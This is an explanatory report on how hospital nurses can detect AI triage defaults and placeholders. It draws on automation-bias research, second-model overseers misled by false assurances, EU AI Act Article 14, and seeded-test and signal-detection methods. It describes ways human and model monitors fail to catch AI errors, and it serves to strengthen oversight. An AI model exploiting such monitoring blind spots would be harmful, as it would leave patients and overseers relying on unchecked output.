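Another way to reduce automation bias is to make people think about the case before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some made their own choice and could change it after they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see the suggestion, and some had to wait for it to appear.

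These measures reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this the most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. A hospital that introduces such a design should expect complaints, and some nurses may gain little from it.

Later work suggests that deciding first can make people resist good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-ray images. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall, but they would have examined the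 images in either case, whereas the hospital's nurses often approve a record without opening the letter.

The new screen makes explicit that the nurse has to decide first on letter 412, because no advice exists. The hospital could have nurses decide first on every letter, which would also protect patients from filler produced by the model. A nurse who opened letter 640 before seeing "routine" would notice at once that it contained nothing to assess.

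But reading every letter would take 100 hours a day, and the assistant would save almost no time, so deciding first is practical only for a small group of letters. The hospital could hide the model's answer until the nurse has entered one for the kinds of letters where a wrong "routine" does the most harm, such as those that mention eyesight or chest pain. A simple word search would find many of these. If it selected 30 a day, the nurses would need three hours to read them.

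### Whether unmarked records look verified

The main objection to marking placeholders is that nurses may trust unmarked records too much. If the screen warns them about letter 412, they may assume someone has checked letters 411 and 413.

Research on news headlines gives this objection some support. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when only some false headlines carry a warning. Their first experiment had 5,271 participants. Compared with a control group that saw no warnings, people who saw them rated the labelled headlines as less accurate but the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate. In the second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing.

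| Labels on the headlines | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus confirmations on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The figures are the percentages of headlines that people would consider sharing. Warnings cut sharing of the headlines that carried them by almost half, but raised sharing of headlines without one by about a fifth. Also labelling some headlines as confirmed removed that increase, apparently because people then took a headline without any label to be unchecked.

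The effect does not always appear. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) also attached "Disputed" and "Rated false" labels to headlines, and found that the labels did not change how accurate people thought unlabelled headlines were. However, a general warning about misleading stories made people doubt true headlines too. This is a reason not to put a banner such as "some recommendations may be missing" above the nurse's whole list.

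Some extra trust in unmarked records would be justified. Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of the news, so a missing warning is weak evidence about a headline. But the hospital's software can mark every default, because it inserts them itself. If it does so reliably, a nurse can correctly infer that a model wrote every unmarked recommendation. The nurse would be mistaken to infer that those recommendations are correct, or that none of them is filler.

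A rough calculation shows how much harm this mistake could do. On the earlier assumptions, defaults hide about 2.5 urgent letters a day, and the model itself rates about five more as routine. Nurses catch half of each group. If marking the defaults led nurses to catch every urgent letter among them, they would find about 1.25 more a day.

Now suppose marks make nurses approve the model's own mistakes more often, by the same proportion as in the sharing experiment. The approval rate would rise from 50% to about 61%, and nurses would miss about 0.5 more urgent letters a day. The marks would still help overall. Their benefit would disappear only if nurses caught 25% of the model's mistakes instead of 50%.

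This calculation applies a result about news to a medical task, so it shows only that the objection probably doesn't outweigh the benefit. The net benefit would be smaller if defaults were rarer. With nine defaults a day, the lower estimate from Verma's data, marks would reveal fewer than one urgent letter a day, and nurses would gain nothing if they missed 0.5 more urgent letters a day elsewhere.

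The confirmations in the headline experiment suggest a remedy, but the hospital can't copy them directly. Fact-checkers had confirmed those headlines, but a green tick on letter 411 would be falsely reassuring because nobody has confirmed the model's answer. The label "Model's suggestion, not checked" would be more accurate, and it could appear once, as the heading of the urgency column, instead of on 975 rows. None of these experiments tested such a label, so the hospital should measure how often nurses catch the model's ordinary mistakes before and after it introduces the marks.

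### When the overseer is another model

Some organizations have a second model check the first model's output. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the second model may not use a mark as its designers expect.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in functions that came with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances, which reported a safety check that was missing, and others were false alarms, which reported that an existing check was missing. With true notes, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions, but with false assurances it found 64%. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations. The models often responded to an alarm by looking for the check and finding it. The Nottingham readers likewise coped better with false alarms than with missing alarms.

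"No concerning features identified" is an assurance, so a second model may accept it too. Displaying the evidence beside the claim might not be enough. When Liu and Gao printed the line of code that contradicted a false assurance, the models did no better. They improved when a separate request checked each claim first and the software listed the refuted ones as contradicted by the code. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for another model was half as large and could have been due to chance. In earlier trials, removing the refuted claims without comment helped less than showing that they were wrong.

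This is a reason for the hospital to give the second model the fixed sentence recommended earlier, which states the conclusion directly. If the hospital instead passed on the fragment of text that letter 412 produced, the second model would have to work out what went wrong.

Models can also be too quick to reject answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models approve or reject restaurant recommendations using customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, a description of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. The models could always see the evidence against each wrong recommendation, and they rejected at least 99% of the wrong ones on average, with or without a trace. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace raised the models' rejection rate for correct recommendations from 39%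 to 60%.

Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced these false rejections substantially. For the model most prone to them, the rate under the most elaborate trace fell from 96% to 65%. Even with the labels, the traces made three of the five models reject more correct work. Two Claude models changed little.

These results are consistent with Liu and Gao's if what matters is how easily a model can find contrary evidence. A missing safety check is harder to find than a negative review because there is no text to read. The hospital should give a second model the original letter as well as the record, and label each value with its origin and the letter it belongs to. It should also count how many sound recommendations the second model rejects, since each rejection would send another letter to a nurse. Neither study included human overseers, so these findings are a poor guide to how nurses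 would respond.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses and some regulated products. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems, including their screens, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to:

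- understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
- correctly interpret the output
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely.

The article does not mention defaults or missing outputs. Still, a nurse who mistakes the default on letter 412 for the model's assessment has not interpreted the output correctly, and the old screen gave the nurse no way to detect the failure. Such a screen is hard to reconcile with the requirements, although this is an interpretation that no court has ruled on.

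Responsibility for the display may be divided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the provider, which develops the system, must enable awareness of automation bias, while the bias occurs at the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The paper argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a company could sell the hospital an assistant that marks every default, and the hospital could copy the results into its own booking screen without the marks. Article 14 allows a provider to specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so the company could require any connected screen to show each result's origin. If the hospital builds the assistant itself, it may be both provider and deployer.

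The paper also notes that automation bias is hard to prove, partly because the right decision is often unknown. Provenance records would help with placeholders because they could show that a nurse approved a value no model had produced, although the nurse might have read the letter and independently reached the same answer.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on two dates:

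| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the regulated products, so the later date would probably apply if the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device. Annex III also includes systems that triage emergency patients. A tool for routine referrals may not fit that description, but a hospital that uses the same software in its emergency department should plan for December 2027.

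Technical standards could eventually specify how a screen presents missing outputs. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality.

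## Testing whether overseers can tell the difference

The new screen for letter 412 should make a nurse read the letter, but the hospital has to measure what nurses do to know whether it does. The easiest evidence to get is already in the hospital's records.

### Comparing approvals in the logs

An auditor can find the old defaults by their fixed wording and compare them with the letters that the model itself marked "routine". Letters the model marked urgent should stay out of the comparison, because nurses may treat them differently. Suppose a month of records looks like this:

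| | Placeholders | Model judgments of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 94% | 95% |
| Urgency changed | 5% | 4% |
| Only the reason changed | 1% | 1% |
| Median time on the record | 14 seconds | 15 seconds |

The nurses handled both kinds of record in almost the same way, as they would if they couldn't tell the two apart. Fourteen seconds is also far too little time to read a four-page letter. The auditor should use the median time because a nurse who leaves a record open over lunch would distort the mean.

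The approval rate has other possible explanations. "Routine" is usually correct, so nurses who read every letter would still approve most defaults. But if 10% of the letters are urgent, careful nurses would change at least ten of every 100 defaults. These nurses changed the urgency or reason of only six, so they approved at least four that were wrong.

Nurses might also notice that something is odd and approve anyway. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of its ratings and showed the ratings to experts. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct rating. Someone who saw only logs of those revisions would have concluded that the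 experts barely noticed the errors.

A one-point gap in approvals could also be chance, because with 750 placeholders in a month, the margin of error on 94% is about 1.7 points. A much larger gap would be easier to detect but still hard to interpret. Long letters may fail more often, and nurses may read them more carefully, so the auditor should compare letters of similar length.

### Planting known placeholders

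A seeded test avoids most of these problems because the hospital knows the right answer in advance. The hospital puts placeholders among ordinary letters and counts how many the nurses catch.

Airports have tested their screeners in a similar way for years. Their software projects pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that a screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the image was fake. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of the fake threats.

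The hospital's version needs more care, because a fake patient could take a real appointment. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes how researchers solved a similar problem at a breast screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. They invented names and identity numbers for the cases and blocked them from any official report. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal result. Nobody reported recognising an inserted case.

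The hospital can use old letters from patients whom specialists have since seen, because it now knows how urgent each one was. It changes the names, gives each letter a hidden test label, and makes the booking software refuse any record with that label. Someone should check that the software refuses these records before the first test letter goes in. A stand-in for the model then returns a broken output, as in the earlier test of the software, so the placeholder reaches the nurse by the usual route. If a nurse tries to phone the family doctor about a test letter, the software shows that it is a test.

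The letters must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that almost one in six projected threats lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, and that screeners detected these more easily. The effect was small; without the unnatural angles, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. A referral dated two years ago could make it much more obvious that the letter is a test.

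For each test letter, the nurse should first decide on the urgency as usual. After the decision is saved, the software should ask whether the screen showed a recommendation from the model, a default, or no recommendation. It should ask the same question about a random sample of ordinary letters, because otherwise the question would reveal which letters are tests.

For an urgent letter with a default of "routine", the two answers combine like this:

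| Nurse's decision | Nurse says the model wrote "routine" | Nurse says it was a default |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Reading the letter caught the error | The nurse recognised the placeholder and acted |
| Routine | The nurse mistook the placeholder for advice | The nurse recognised it but still got the urgency wrong |

The bottom row contains two failures that need different remedies. A better mark may help a nurse who mistook the placeholder for advice, but it would do little for one who recognised the default and approved it to save time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between cues that fail because they aren't available, because the overseer doesn't notice them, and because the overseer misinterprets them. The auditor can check a screenshot to see whether the mark appeared, then ask the nurse what it meant.

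Asking overseers about the origin also guards against crediting them for lucky catches. Chen and colleagues did so by recording the reason their model overseers gave for each rejection. When a model rejected a planted error, it named the requirement the recommendation had violated 98% of the time.

### Ability and willingness to flag

Suppose nurses say "default" for 70% of the placeholders (the hit rate) and 10% of the genuine model judgments (the false-alarm rate). Both rates are necessary because a nurse who calls everything a default would have a perfect hit rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about testing people who check AI output, since scoring only the errors they catch rewards people for being suspicious.

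Signal detection theory separates two things that affect these rates: how well a nurse can tell placeholders from real judgments, and how readily the nurse flags a record. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that every record arouses some suspicion. Placeholders arouse more on average, but some arouse less than some real judgments do. A nurse flags a record when the suspicion passes a threshold.

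Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, measures where the nurse puts the threshold. Both calculations use a function, *z*, that converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 10% becomes −1.282.

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.806

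*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) = 0.379

A d′ of 0 would mean nurses flag placeholders no more often than genuine judgments. At 1.8, they can tell the two apart fairly well but still make many mistakes. A positive *c* means they are reluctant to flag, and a negative *c* means they flag readily.

| Placeholders flagged | Genuine judgments flagged | d′ | *c* | Compared with the first row |
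|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | |
| 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | Equally able, more willing to flag |
| 50% | 3.5% | 1.81 | 0.91 | Equally able, less willing to flag |
| 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | Better able to tell them apart |

In a test with equal numbers of placeholders and genuine judgments, nurses in the first two rows would both be right 80% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI advice often report only accuracy and agreement, which can hide a change in the threshold. At the hospital, with 975 model judgments a day, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean about 98 unnecessary flags a day, and 30% would mean about 293. If nurses spend six minutes on each, the time spent on them would rise from about 10 hours a day to 29.

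Telling nurses to be more suspicious will probably just move the threshold. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people who were falsely told they were missing cancers missed fewer afterwards but raised more false alarms. A clear mark should raise d′, because it gives nurses information they did not have.

If the mark works well, nurses may catch every placeholder. The *z* of 100% is infinite, so the formula gives no usable result. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total, which turns 60 out of 60 into 60.5 out of 61, or 99.2%. The hospital should apply the same correction to false alarms.

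### How many test letters are enough

A perfect score on 60 test letters is just compatible, at 95% confidence, with nurses missing about 5% of placeholders. If they miss 5%, the chance that they catch all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. After a perfect score, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Test letters, none missed | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
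| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss in 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. If 2.5 urgent letters a day have a placeholder and nurses miss 5% of them, they miss one urgent patient about every eight days.

The hospital should count misses on urgent letters separately, since those are the misses that hurt patients. It also shouldn't draw conclusions about individual nurses from a small test. If five nurses share 60 letters, each sees 12, and a nurse who catches all 12 could still have a true miss rate of 22%.

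Airport data suggest how many test cases are needed to compare individuals fairly. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. When nearly everyone scored well, reaching 0.7 took up to 189 threats. Reaching 0.9, which is better if a score can affect someone's job, took between 357 and 728. A nurse who sees one test letter per working day would need about five months to reach 100, so the hospital should use the test to judge the screen rather than individual nurses.

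### Why a test with many placeholders is too easy

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of the same problem in cancer screening.

The effect also occurs in experts at work. After the nine months of secret testing, Evans and colleagues had six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

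| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work. The two settings differed in how rare cancers were, but the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on the laboratory session. That knowledge should have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers.

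Most of the effect comes from a change in the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average shift may be overestimated. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, a range that includes the hospital's rate of 2.5%.

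So nurses who flag 70% of placeholders in a test where half the letters have one might flag only 50% in ordinary work. The table above shows such a shift, in which the miss rate rises from 30% to 50% even though d′ stays at 1.81. The test would then have understated the number of missed placeholders by two-fifths.

Nurses might shift less than people in these experiments. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, and nurses rarely learn whether a recommendation was a placeholder. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback did the reverse, applying a category more broadly as it became rarer. These effects of feedback are another reason to hold back the results until a seeded test is over.

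A second nurse may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but the students shared a tendency to miss cancerous cells because those cells were rare.

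The hospital should therefore add test letters slowly. Five a day would raise the share of letters with a placeholder from 2.5% to only about 3%, and the hospital would have 60 results after 12 working days.

Even a slow test can change what it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered extra test targets among the trials, apparently because targets then seemed more common. Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the test ones, so a hospital that seeds defaults might help its nurses notice defaults but not filler written by the model. Test items can also be easier than real ones. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected 79% of the objects that undercover testers tried to smuggle through, a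 smaller share than of the projected images.

Marking every default will make unmarked placeholders even rarer. A nurse might then see one only when a fault removes the mark, perhaps once in several thousand letters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The hospital should not rely on nurses to notice when the marks stop working.

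### A randomised comparison

A seeded test measures how well nurses do with one screen. To find out how much the mark helps, the hospital has to compare the marked screen with the old display while keeping everything else the same.

Such experiments can run inside live work. Epping and colleagues randomly divided 290 users of a medical labelling app into four groups. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. The app also mixed in images with known answers to give users feedback, and the researchers varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. When the share was 50% instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work but raised more false alarms.

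The hospital's trial could last eight weeks, or 40 working days. Each of the five nurses would use the old and new displays for four weeks each, in random order. Test letters would show the full default record on the old display and a blank urgency field on the new one. Mixing the displays in one list would be a mistake, because the marks could make unmarked records look verified, as they did with news headlines.

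No real patient should depend on an unmarked placeholder, so during the trial a nurse outside it would read every real letter that the model failed to assess. Twenty-five test letters a day would take their place, keeping placeholders about as common as before. Five would be urgent and 20 routine, which is twice the usual share of urgent letters. This would keep the trial short without teaching nurses that a placeholder means an emergency.

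The main outcome is the share of urgent test letters to which nurses assign a lower urgency. It measures the nurses' decisions because those are what would affect a patient. The hospital should also record reading time, nurses' answers about origin, and how often nurses correct the model's own mistakes on ordinary letters. If they correct those mistakes less often with the new display, they may be trusting unmarked records too much.

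**The size of the test** depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If nurses miss 50% of urgent test letters on the old display and 25% on the new one, 58 urgent letters per display give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The hospital would have 100 per display. The extra letters help because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar, so they provide less information than decisions by different nurses. Detecting a drop in misses from 50% to 40% would take about 390 letters per display, which is probably too many for one hospital.

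The hospital must write down the stopping rule before the trial starts. If someone checks the results ten times and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, a useless mark will appear to work about one time in five. The hospital should analyse the results twice, after 100 urgent letters and after all 200. It should stop after the first analysis only if *p* is below 0.001, for example if nurses missed 25 of 50 on the old display and 8 of 50 on the new one. It should stop immediately, whatever the results, if a test record reaches the booking system or the extra work delays real urgent letters.

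In this design, nurses who use the new display first learn that placeholders exist and may then look for them on the old one, which would make the mark seem less useful than it is. The auditor can check for this by comparing only the first four weeks, although five nurses are too few for a precise comparison. An organisation with dozens of overseers should keep each person on one display, as Epping and colleagues did.

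### Signs that the system has decayed

A good result applies only to the software and staff the hospital tested. If a new version of the booking screen stops showing the mark, the count of warnings described earlier should reveal it, but that count won't show whether nurses still respond to the marks they see.

Sending a small number of test letters indefinitely can do that. Suppose the hospital sends one urgent test letter each working day and nurses normally catch 95% of them. If it investigated whenever they missed two in a row, false alarms would occur about once every 420 working days. If an update dropped the mark and the catch rate fell to 50%, two misses in a row would occur after six working days on average.

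Ordinary records can show decay too:

- **Nurses mark too few unassessed letters as urgent.** If 10% are urgent, nurses should find about 75 among the 750 in a month. A count of 40 would be very unlikely by chance and could mean that they have started to choose "routine" without reading.
- **Reading times fall.** A median of 20 seconds on letters that used to take six minutes has much the same meaning.
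- **Old default text reappears with the origin "model".** Some part of the software is probably inserting the default again and labelling it wrongly.
- **Test scores approach 100%.** Nurses may have improved, or they may recognise the letters. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the projected images every year, and they recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate nears 90%.
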